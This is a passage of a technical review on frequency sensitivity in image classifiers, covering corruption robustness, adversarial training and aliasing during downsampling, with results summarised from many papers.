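Among CIFAR-10 networks that differed in augmentation or in how many connections the researchers had removed, no measure was consistently the best predictor. Ordinary test accuracy was often a strong predictor for low-frequency shifts but a weaker one for pixelation and noise. The amplitude and phase measures also did not explain most of the differences between networks on high-frequency corruptions, where a frequency account should do best.

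Vaish and colleagues' wave augmentation made networks more robust to waves but brought only modest and inconsistent gains on natural shifts. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 70.8 to 72.0 percent, a gain only slightly larger than on the original test set. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent. ResNet-18's accuracy fell slightly on both sets.

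### Models that outperform people

The frequency argument is meant to explain why networks fail on pictures that people handle well, but the best models no longer fail this way on ordinary damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen noise, blur and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C may only reflect that exposure. They designed six distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain and tested 19 people in a laboratory and a large set of models.

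People and models sorted pictures into 16 categories. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five levels of corruption severity. EVA, the best model overall, is a large vision transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
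| Bent vertical lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Pasted-on picture patches | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA did about as well as the average person on two distortions and better on the other four. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also beat the average person overall, with 54.1 and 50.2 percent. ResNet-50, the kind of network used in much of the frequency research, did far worse than the average person. The human advantage that premise 3 is meant to explain therefore exists over many networks trained only on ImageNet, but not over neural networks in general. EVA outperformed the average person without a filter that imitates human vision.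 LAION-C doesn't test adversarial perturbations, so these results don't bear on that part of the premise.

Some of the models' lead may come from cues that people ignore. The shapes and patches cover about 60 to 93 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. When they trained one model on the distortions, its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51 to 94 percent, so the distorted pictures still contained a lot of information about the label that people were not using. This resembles premise 1, but the researchers didn't measure the frequencies of that information.

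The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how far two observers agree on which pictures they get wrong, beyond what their accuracies predict. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical patterns of error. No model scored above about 0.45. These scores are hard to interpret because each person saw different pictures, so the study has no figure for agreement between people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models now outperform people on some corruptions, and that the highest possible error consistency depends on how closely two observers match in accuracy. A model that is right far more often than people can't reach 1, however similar its remaining mistakes are.

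## How adversarial training changes frequency sensitivity

Adversarial training limits the size of the perturbations a network learns to withstand, but not their frequency, yet it still changes which frequencies the network responds to. If networks became robust by no longer using fine detail, that would support Premise 3, because it would suggest that the fine detail had been causing their failures.

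### Fewer errors from fine waves, more from coarse ones

The standard finding comes from Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat maps of CIFAR-10 networks, where an adversarially trained network made far fewer errors than an ordinary one under high-frequency noise but more under the lowest-frequency noise. It made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network when the noise was stronger (norm 8) and had at most one cycle down and across the image.

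The perturbations used to attack the ordinary network spread their energy almost evenly over all frequencies, while those used against the adversarially trained network concentrated it at low frequencies, much as natural photographs do. The resemblance is only rough, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They found that CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed to fool an adversarially trained network still had more high-frequency energy than the originals. When they swapped frequencies between each picture and its perturbed copy, the copy's middle and high frequencies did most of the harm to an ordinary network, while its low and middle frequencies did most of the harm to an adversarially trained one.

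Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same shift in the gradients of networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These adversarially trained networks appeared most sensitive to low frequencies, which summing over rings can't explain because it exaggerates high ones. The ordinary SVHN network was already biased toward low frequencies. On ImageNet, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations for an ordinary vision transformer differed from those for an adversarially trained one mainly in being stronger at middle frequencies. The frequencies a network becomes less sensitive to therefore depend on the dataset.

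These results concern sensitivity, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training also made the network rely less on high frequencies. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed everything above 7 cycles per image, their ordinary network lost 70 points of accuracy, while their adversarially trained network lost 5.5, falling from 81.6 to 76.1 percent. But on their ImageNet subset, the two networks were equally accurate after low-pass filtering.

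*Natural Jammers* (2026) uses low-pass filters to compare an ordinary ImageNet network with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and concludes that some predictions rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a changed answer after filtering is weak evidence of a shortcut. Even in a comparison set, filtering with a cutoff of 50 cycles per image lowered accuracy from 100 to 85.1 percent.

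### What robustness costs on damaged pictures

In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 96 to 87 percent and on foggy ones from 90 to 73 percent. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 77 to 81 percent, but the mean corruption error also rose, from 100 to 108. Fog and brightness changes caused this increase. The ordinary network made few errors on either, and adversarial training more than doubled those errors. Without those two corruptions, the mean corruption error would be 84.

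The adversarially trained network was as accurate on brightened pictures as on clean ones, so its extra errors on brightened pictures reflect its lower overall accuracy. We can therefore infer little about frequency from the brightness result. Fog, however, did cause additional errors.

The balance also depends on the strength of training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits ε on the total length of the perturbation. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

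| Limit ε in training | Average over corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6 | 60.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 85.1 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Mild adversarial training gave most of the benefit against noise, and stronger training undid the gain in average accuracy. Accuracy on fog and reduced contrast fell with each increase in training strength. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed pictures. It avoided the loss on fog, scoring 88.2 percent there and 82.9 percent on average, but its accuracy on reduced contrast still fell, to 68.6 percent.

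Yin and colleagues attribute the loss on fog to greater use of low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues' results on their ImageNet subset make that hard to accept as the whole explanation:

| Network | Clean | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies by a penalty | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

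The second and third networks are both most sensitive to low frequencies, but only the adversarially trained one did badly on fog and reduced contrast.

### Fine features or weak ones

Adversarial training might remove fine features because they are fine, or because they are weak compared with the perturbations the attacker is allowed to use. An invented example shows the difference between these explanations.

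Suppose every picture contains a coarse wave and a fine wave, and the sign of each points to "cat" or "dog". The fine wave has a strength of 0.5 and always points to the right label. The coarse wave has a strength of 3 and is right 90 percent of the time. An attacker can change the picture by a total length of up to ε:

| Attacker's limit ε | Accuracy using only the fine wave | Accuracy using only the coarse wave |
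|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 90% |

Ordinary training favours the fine wave. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.25 does too, because the attacker can't reverse the fine wave, which has a strength of 0.5. With a limit of 1, the attacker can reverse the fine wave in every picture, so adversarial training favours the coarse wave. No classifier that combines the two waves can exceed 90 percent accuracy at that limit.

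If the strengths and accuracies are swapped, the coarse wave is faint and always predicts the label correctly, while the fine wave is strong and predicts it correctly 90 percent of the time. Adversarial training with a limit of 1 then makes the network stop using the coarse wave and keep using the fine one. The attacker's limit treats all frequencies alike, so whether the network keeps using a feature depends only on the feature's strength relative to that limit. In photographs, fine waves are usually the weak ones because of the 1/f law, so adversarial training usually stops the network from using fine detail.

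This account may also explain why adversarially trained networks have trouble with fog and low contrast. A network that has learned to ignore changes of up to 1 might also ignore a coarse wave of strength 3 once low contrast has reduced it to 0.6. Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty changes only the balance of sensitivity between frequencies and doesn't train the network to ignore weak signals, which would explain why their network performed better.

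A direct test would be to swap the low and high frequencies in photographs, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did, and then adversarially train networks on them. If strength is what matters, these networks should stop relying on low frequencies.

Shao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that losing fine detail is not the main source of robustness. Their brain-guided networks became more robust without adversarial training, and the perturbation spectra shifted slightly from the highest octave towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Phase scrambling shifted the spectra of other networks much further in the same direction but improved robustness only modestly. They conclude that the shift in the brain-guided networks is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

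### More human in some ways, less in others

Adversarial training might make networks behave more like people if it removes detail that people can't use. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested this in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, using 17 sets of altered pictures that had human results. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained at ε = 3. The last row gives the share of pictures named by their shape when shape and texture conflicted. The total includes answers that matched neither, so the human figure is lower than the shape bias of 99 percent.

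| Test | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |
| High-passed | 33.7% | 26.2% | 46.4% |
| Low-passed | 39.0% | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| Uniform noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.4% |
| Named by shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 77.6% |

Adversarial training brought the network's reliance on shape closer to people's. It also made the network's errors slightly more like theirs, with error consistency rising from 0.18 to 0.24. But accuracy on low-contrast pictures dropped from well above the human level to about half of it. Uniform noise also did more harm than before, whereas on CIFAR-10-C adversarial training made noise less harmful.

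Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the gain on shape to networks relying less on fine texture and more on coarse outlines. They attribute the losses to differences between the spectra of the test and training pictures. The shift away from fine texture fits the drop in accuracy on high-passed pictures, which occurred in every network they tested. In a small transformer, accuracy on those pictures fell from 69.8 percent, far above the human level, to 37.0 percent.

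The second idea fits the results less well. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50 did slightly better on low-pass filtered images, even though their spectrum is very unusual. Its largest loss was on images with reduced contrast, which keep the same balance between coarse and fine detail. The weaker signal in those images is a simpler explanation for the loss.

Gavrikov and colleagues also compared two kinds of limit on the perturbation, choosing strengths that gave similar accuracy on clean pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with a limit of 4 brightness steps per pixel scored 30.7 percent on high-passed pictures, while one trained with a limit on the total change scored 26.2 percent. This may be because a limit on the total change leaves small, sharp details open to attack. A total change of 3 can turn three black pixels white, whereas an attacker limited to 4 steps per pixel can barely alter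 a strong edge. The network would then keep using fine detail that the attacker can't overpower.

### Why the recognition channel seems to widen

Subramanian and colleagues reached an apparently different result with critical band masking. They tested ResNet-50 networks trained at ten strengths, from ε = 0 to ε = 5. As the training became stronger, accuracy under attack rose and the recognition channel widened, moving further from the human width. Because the networks differ only in training strength, the researchers infer that adversarial training causes the widening, but this doesn't show that the wider channel causes the robustness.

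Channel width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 66 percent of the variance in accuracy under attack within this series. This is weaker evidence than it would be with more networks, because three unrelated random measurements would on average explain about a third of the variance among ten networks. Under a weaker attack, of 4 brightness steps per pixel, width no longer correlated significantly with robustness. The researchers suggest that even mild adversarial training protects against that attack, leaving little variation to explain.

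The evidence that the channel widens steadily as ε increases is also weaker than it first appears. According to Subramanian and colleagues' supplement, the networks with ε = 1, 3 and 5 scored below 50 percent on the low-contrast pictures even without noise, so they could not be tested. Yet the main text describes the network with ε = 1 as having the widest channel. The supplement's fitted curves give widths of 4.5 octaves at ε = 0, 3.9 at 0.03 and 0.05, 4.9 at 0.1, and 6.4 at 0.25, the last with a standard error of about 1.5.

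A wider channel seems to contradict Yin and colleagues' heat maps, in which adversarial training reduced sensitivity to fine waves. But the experiments measured different things:

| | Yin and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added signal | One wave at a time | Noise one octave wide |
| Typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Pictures | Colour, full contrast, 32 pixels wide | Grey, 20 percent contrast, 224 pixels wide |
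| Score | Error at one fixed strength | Noise needed to cut accuracy to 50 percent |

Reducing contrast to a fifth makes the same noise five times as strong relative to the picture. Subramanian and colleagues' noise is therefore equivalent to noise of 0.1 to 0.8 on a full-contrast picture, so Yin and colleagues' waves are close in strength to the weakest noise in the masking test. Yin and colleagues' 32-pixel pictures also contain nothing above 16 cycles per image along the rows, so "high frequency" on their maps overlaps with the middle of the masking test's range.

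The fitted curves also show where the channel widened. Each extra point means half the tolerance for noise:

| Centre of noise band, in cycles per image | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 28 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 56 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 112 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Almost all of the widening is toward low frequencies. The more robust network tolerates about half as much low-frequency noise as before, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding at the lowest frequencies. At high frequencies, the heat maps show a clear improvement, but the masking test shows almost no change.

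Poor handling of low contrast could account for that remaining difference. If adversarially trained networks cope badly with low-contrast pictures, as Gavrikov and colleagues found, they should tolerate less noise of every kind in the masking test. A measured score can't exceed 4, and the ordinary network already scored 4 in the middle bands, so a general loss of tolerance could raise the score only in the outer bands, which would make the curve look wider. The score rose by only 0.3 in the finest band but by about 1 in the two coarsest, so adversarial training could still have made the network better with fine noise relative to coarse noise.

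Gavrikov and Keuper's 2024 version of the test supports this reading, since the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest channels once the researchers corrected for accuracy on low-contrast pictures. But when Subramanian and colleagues tried a similar correction on some of their networks, the channels changed little. Testing the whole series on full-contrast pictures, and adding noise levels below 0.02, would show whether adversarial training really widens the channel.

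## Aliasing when networks downsample

Most image networks shrink the picture as they process it. If they keep too few samples, a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one, and later layers may respond to it as if it were real. This effect, called aliasing, could make fine detail harmful even to a network that has learned nothing from it. Premise 3 would then be right that failures depend on fine detail but wrong about the reason. The filter in premise 4 would have to act inside the network, before each reduction in size.

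### How a fine wave becomes a coarse one

According to the sampling theorem, samples taken at regular intervals determine a signal uniquely if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate. A row of pixels has one sample per pixel, so its limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Keeping only every second pixel lowers the limit to 0.25.

A wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel is above the new limit. At the remaining pixels, which have positions 2n, its value is

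$$\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.4\cdot 2n)=\cos(2\pi n-0.4\pi n)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.1\cdot 2n)$$

When a network keeps every second pixel, waves of 0.4 and 0.1 cycles per pixel can both give 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and 1 at the first six pixels kept, so it is impossible to tell from the samples which wave was in the picture. At 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, the original wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel has 24 cycles per degree, which people see only at high contrast. The false wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel has 6, which they see well.

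Keeping every second pixel generally turns a frequency f between 0.25 and 0.5 into 0.5 − f, which is called folding. In a 224-pixel picture, detail between 56 and 84 cycles per image would land between 28 and 56, the band that people used to recognise objects in Subramanian and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the rule for two dimensions. If a layer keeps one pixel in r along each row and column, the new Fourier transform is

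$$X'[k,l]=\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{a,b=0}^{r-1}X\!\left[k+\frac{aN}{r},\;l+\frac{bN}{r}\right]$$

where X is the old transform and N is the number of pixels along each side of the picture. For r = 2, each new coefficient is the average of four old ones, only one of which has the right frequency.

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur the picture before downsampling. Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels leaves 31 percent of the strength of a wave at 0.4 cycles per pixel. A three-pixel filter with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ leaves 10 percent, while keeping 90 percent of the strength of a wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel.

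### Where networks alias

In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) state that to avoid aliasing, each step must turn a signal that its input grid can represent into one that its output grid can represent. Ordinary convolution meets this condition because it only strengthens or weakens frequencies already in the signal. Strided convolution, which moves the kernel S pixels at a time, doesn't meet it because it is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels. It therefore needs a blur that removes all frequencies above 1/(2S) cycles per pixel.

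Max pooling, which replaces each small block of values with the largest, can alias both when it discards values and when it picks the maximum, because picking a maximum creates new frequencies. So does the ReLU, the common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. Squaring shows how this works:

$$\cos^2(2\pi\cdot 0.3\,n)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.6\,n)$$

A ReLU can add a wave of 0.6 cycles per pixel to one of 0.3. The pixels can't represent 0.6, so the new wave appears at 0.4. On typical inputs, a polynomial of degree four approximates the ReLU with an error below 1 percent, and such a polynomial can raise the highest frequency fourfold. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore enlarge the grid by a factor U before the ReLU and blur the signal to remove frequencies above 1/(2L) cycles per original pixel. They keep UL at least 4 so that the enlarged grid can represent the fourfold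 increase.

Vision transformers rarely downsample after their first step, which cuts the picture into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is a convolution with a stride of 16. A 224-pixel picture becomes 14 patches across, so anything above 7 cycles per image can alias. A blur strong enough to prevent this would remove most of the detail, so they replace the single large step with several smaller ones, each with its own filter.

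Aliasing can also happen before the picture reaches the network, when software resizes it to the required input size. Shrinking a picture can expose a model to content that people did not see in the original. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba note that attacks on this resizing step work regardless of which classifier follows.

### How the eye avoids false patterns

The retina also samples an image at separate points. At the centre of gaze, its receptors are close enough together to represent detail up to roughly 60 cycles per degree, and the eye's optics blur most finer detail before it reaches them.

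In the 1980s, the vision scientist David Williams used lasers to form very fine stripes, called interference fringes, directly on the retina, avoiding the blur from the eye's optics. When the stripes were too fine for the receptors to sample properly, people saw coarse, wavy stripes that weren't there. The brain evidently doesn't correct this error afterwards. People avoid it in ordinary viewing because the eye's optics blur fine detail before the receptors sample it.

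This supports the structural explanation, but networks are only loosely comparable to the retina. A screen with 60 pixels per degree can't show detail finer than 30 cycles per degree, so the centre of the retina would sample it finely enough even without blur from the eye's optics. But a network that halves the picture's width five times ends up with about two samples per degree. The relevant comparison is with later stages of human vision, where cells combine signals over larger areas, but Williams's experiments don't test those stages.

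### Moving a picture by one pixel

Aliasing makes a network's output depend on exactly where the picture falls on the pixel grid. For example, if a picture has alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, keeping every second pixel across the stripes can leave a uniformly light picture. Moving the stripes by one pixel would make the result uniformly dark.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that slightly shifting or resizing an image can drastically change a real network's output. They attributed this to architectures that ignore the sampling theorem. Training on shifted images doesn't solve the problem, because networks learn to tolerate shifts only in images very similar to typical training images. Modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations, according to the title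 of *Lost in Translation* (2024).

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Richard Zhang proposed blur pooling. The network takes the maximum around every pixel, blurs the result, and then discards pixels. A later method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), compares the possible grids of pixels to keep and picks the one with the most energy. When the picture moves by a whole pixel, the chosen grid moves with it.

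Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, compared both with their own method, which centres a set of smooth sampling functions on the largest value in the layer's input. Consistency is the share of pictures whose label stays the same after a shift. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, they report:

| Downsampling | Consistency | Accuracy | Time for 100 batches |
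|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 92.0% | 0.27 ms |
| Blur pooling | 98.1% | 94.3% | 0.41 ms |
| APS, with blur | 100% | 94.5% | 2.56 ms |
| Gaussian-Hermite | 100% | 95.5% | 2.71 ms |

Blur pooling removed most of the inconsistency with little downside, and it also raised accuracy even though blurring discards information. The perfect consistency scores have two limitations. Singh and colleagues' proof covers only shifts in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, whereas a moving camera brings new content into view. Consistent predictions can also be wrong, as on upside-down pictures, where their network remained 100 percent consistent but was only 49.7 percent accurate.

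Shift consistency is an imperfect measure of aliasing, because APS can give perfect consistency without removing any aliasing. Michaeli and Soudry's ImageNet results show the difference when shifts are smaller than a pixel. They compared an ordinary small transformer with an APS version and an alias-free version, which filters the signal at each downsampling step and around each nonlinearity. The ordinary model's main attention mechanism, which combines information from different patches, needed no change because its weights depend on sums over all positions, and a shift doesn't change those sums.

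| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy at the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| APS | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |

The last column counts a picture as correct only if the model gets it right at all 169 positions in a grid extending 3 pixels each way. The alias-free design also did best under more realistic shifts, including ones that moved content out of the frame. But it takes much longer to train. A larger version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the ordinary model. Michaeli and Soudry describe their tests as adversarial, but the tests only moved the picture, so the results don't show whether the model resists adversarial perturbations.

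### Whether networks learn to prevent aliasing

A convolutional layer could learn to blur before it discards pixels. To check whether trained networks do this, Ribeiro and Schön compared the signal just before and after each downsampling step. They counted a frequency as aliased if at least one wave of the wrong frequency contributed substantially to it. In a 34-layer ImageNet network, about half of all frequency components were aliased, and most of these were mixtures of several waves.

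Ribeiro and Schön also trained networks to sort waves into 400 classes by frequency. A 20-layer network reached 99.2 percent accuracy although more than half of its internal components were aliased. They suggest that its many channels made up for the aliasing. One channel might pass only fine waves and another only coarse ones. A fine wave would still turn into a coarse pattern, but the channel it appeared in would show that it had been fine. They also point out that the sampling theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for recovering a signal, since a signal made of only a few waves can be recovered from fewer samples.

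Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, put the role of multiple channels on a mathematical footing. They used frame theory, the study of how well a set of measurements preserves a signal. For a layer with M filters and a stride of d, acting on a signal of length L, they define the aliasing terms

$$G_n[k]=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat w_j[k]\,\overline{\hat w_j[k-nL/d]}$$

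where ŵ_j is the Fourier transform of filter j and the bar marks a complex conjugate. G₀ measures how strongly the layer passes each frequency. The other terms measure how much it mixes that frequency with the ones that fold onto it. The layer preserves the length of every input, up to a constant factor, exactly when G₀ is the same at all frequencies and the other terms are zero. If that factor is 1, the layer can't enlarge a perturbation.

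Because the formula adds up the filters, aliasing in one channel can cancel aliasing in another. Suppose a layer with a stride of 2 has one filter that adds each pair of neighbouring pixels and another that subtracts them. Each output alone is badly aliased, but both pixels can be recovered exactly from the two together. Ribeiro and Schön's count treats each channel separately, so half the components can be aliased even when the layer has lost no information.

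Haider and colleagues also show that, with suitably scaled random weights, the variance of the aliasing terms lies between 1/M and 2/M, where M is the number of channels. With 256 channels the variance is less than 0.01, so aliasing nearly cancels before training begins. Their results cover only the linear part of a layer with one-dimensional kernels, and they didn't test attacks.

### Attacks that exploit aliasing

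An attacker could use aliasing to hide a large change. If every second pixel becomes 8 steps brighter and the rest 8 steps darker, the average brightness stays the same and the pattern is as fine as the grid allows. If a layer then keeps only the brightened pixels, the resulting picture is 8 steps brighter throughout. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba built a similar attack on a simple edge detector and proposed that ordinary adversarial perturbations work partly this way.

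They tested the idea by redesigning networks to alias less. Besides blurring, they altered the ReLU by shifting its input upwards where necessary, so that at least 60 percent of the values survive. They then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was as follows, with the attack strengths on the paper's own scale:

| Network | No attack | Limit per pixel, strength 2 | Limit per pixel, strength 8 | Limit on total change, strength 2 | Limit on total change, strength 8 |
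|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Input blurred once | 90.8% | 29.7% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| Anti-aliased | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% | 67.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 69.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarially trained, partly anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 74.6% | 38.3% |

Anti-aliasing helped a lot against weak attacks but much less against strong ones. Adding it to adversarial training improved accuracy against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image, but slightly lowered accuracy against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. The adversarial training had used the per-pixel limit, so anti-aliasing seems to help most against attacks the training didn't cover. Blurring would also weaken the small, sharp changes that a limit on the total change allows.

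The gains may partly reflect attacks that stopped too early. Under the strongest attack that limited the total change to an image, the anti-aliased network still classified 64.5 percent of images correctly after one step, but only 14.4 percent after 20. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that they avoided gradient masking because every part of the network is differentiable. This rules out the crudest form of masking, but more steps might still find more errors.

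Ribeiro and Schön found that the share of aliased components was almost the same for pictures their ImageNet network got right and wrong, and that it rose only slightly under PGD attacks. They conclude that aliasing is probably not the main weakness that attacks exploit. But their measure only counts aliased components, so it would not detect an attack that changed what passes through those components without adding to their number.

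### Robust networks and alias-free pooling

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and Adversarial Robust Generalization of CNNs*, found that adversarially trained networks alias significantly less than ordinary ones. They also found that aliasing rises sharply during robust overfitting, when a network keeps improving on its perturbed training images but loses robustness on new ones. They proposed using this rise as a signal to stop training.

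This is a correlation, and reduced aliasing could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Adversarial training usually makes networks respond less to fine detail, which leaves less of it to alias during downsampling.

Building alias-free networks and testing their robustness is a better test. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, compared two pooling methods that do this at each downsampling step. The older one, FLC pooling, takes the Fourier transform, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can represent, and transforms the result back. Its sharp cutoff causes ringing. ASAP, their new method, fades the frequencies out gradually instead. Measured aliasing was 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for plain striding and zero for both new methods. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave these results:

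| Pooling | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | One-step attack | APGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 40.8% | 36.0% | 0.07% |
| FLC | 77.1% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 0.53% |
| ASAP | 77.1% | 50.8% | 57.7% | 0.67% |

APGD, a stronger relative of PGD, defeated the alias-free networks on more than 99 percent of pictures while changing each pixel by at most 1 of its 255 brightness steps. Networks can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial attacks without aliasing during pooling. The nonlinearities could still cause aliasing, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that downsampling is the main cause of the vulnerability.

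The gain on corrupted pictures is more promising, but its size is uncertain because the ordinary ImageNet networks came pretrained from a software library, while Grabinski and colleagues trained each of the others once themselves. On CIFAR-10, where they trained every network with the same settings and five random seeds, ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

Alias-free pooling had a clearer benefit in adversarial training that uses one-step attacks to save computation. This training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists one-step attacks but has no protection against attacks with more steps. Across three runs of an 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD averaged 21.1 percent with ordinary pooling (standard deviation 14.9) and 32.7 percent with ASAP (standard deviation 0.6). The results for ordinary pooling are consistent with one run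 collapsing to zero and the other two reaching about 32 percent, so ASAP seems to have prevented the collapse without making successful runs much more robust. In a network design where ordinary pooling was already stable, the difference was only 0.7 points.

### Less aliasing or more blur

Every filter that reduces aliasing also weakens fine waves, and this weakening could help for reasons unrelated to aliasing. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) give such a reason for average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean. They measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient.

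A unit that averages a values gives each a weight of 1/a, so its gradient has length

$$\sqrt{a\cdot\frac{1}{a^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt a}$$

A unit with random weights of the usual size, about 1/√a, has a gradient of length 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that these factors multiply through a whole network at the start of training. With n average-pooling layers over blocks of a₁ to a_n values, the gradient of each output score scales as

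$$\lVert\nabla_x f_k\rVert_2\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}}$$

Strided convolution does not produce this reduction. The proof doesn't involve frequency or aliasing, and it would still hold if each average covered values scattered across the picture.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the prediction with 20 networks for each type of pooling. Average pooling gave more robust networks than max pooling or striding, with about the same accuracy. Three layers that each averaged blocks of four should have made the gradient an eighth as long, but the benefit was smaller than the theorem implied because training made the gradients about ten times as large as at the start.

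Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's blurred-input network partly controls for the effect of blur. Its filter, with weights in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1, reduces waves above 0.25 cycles per pixel to at most a quarter of their strength. These are the waves that would alias when the network first halves the picture's resolution. On CIFAR-10, blurring the input gave about a third of the full method's gain against the weakest per-pixel attack. On TinyImageNet it gave almost no gain, with 4.2 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.8 for the anti-aliased one. Aliasing of the input's own fine detail therefore explains little of the vulnerability on TinyImageNet. But the full method blurs the signal many times and also changes the ReLU, so its larger gain could come from preventing aliasing deeper in the network, from the extra smoothing or from the new ReLU. The full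 method also cut accuracy on clean TinyImageNet pictures from 66.6 to 48.5 percent.

Low-frequency attacks are further evidence against aliasing as the main cause. A typical ImageNet network halves the width of a 224-pixel picture five times, and waves below 14 cycles per image don't alias in the first three halvings. Guo and colleagues used faint perturbations below that limit to fool an undefended network on every picture. Nonlinearities can turn coarse waves into finer ones that alias later, but the attack added no fine detail to the picture.

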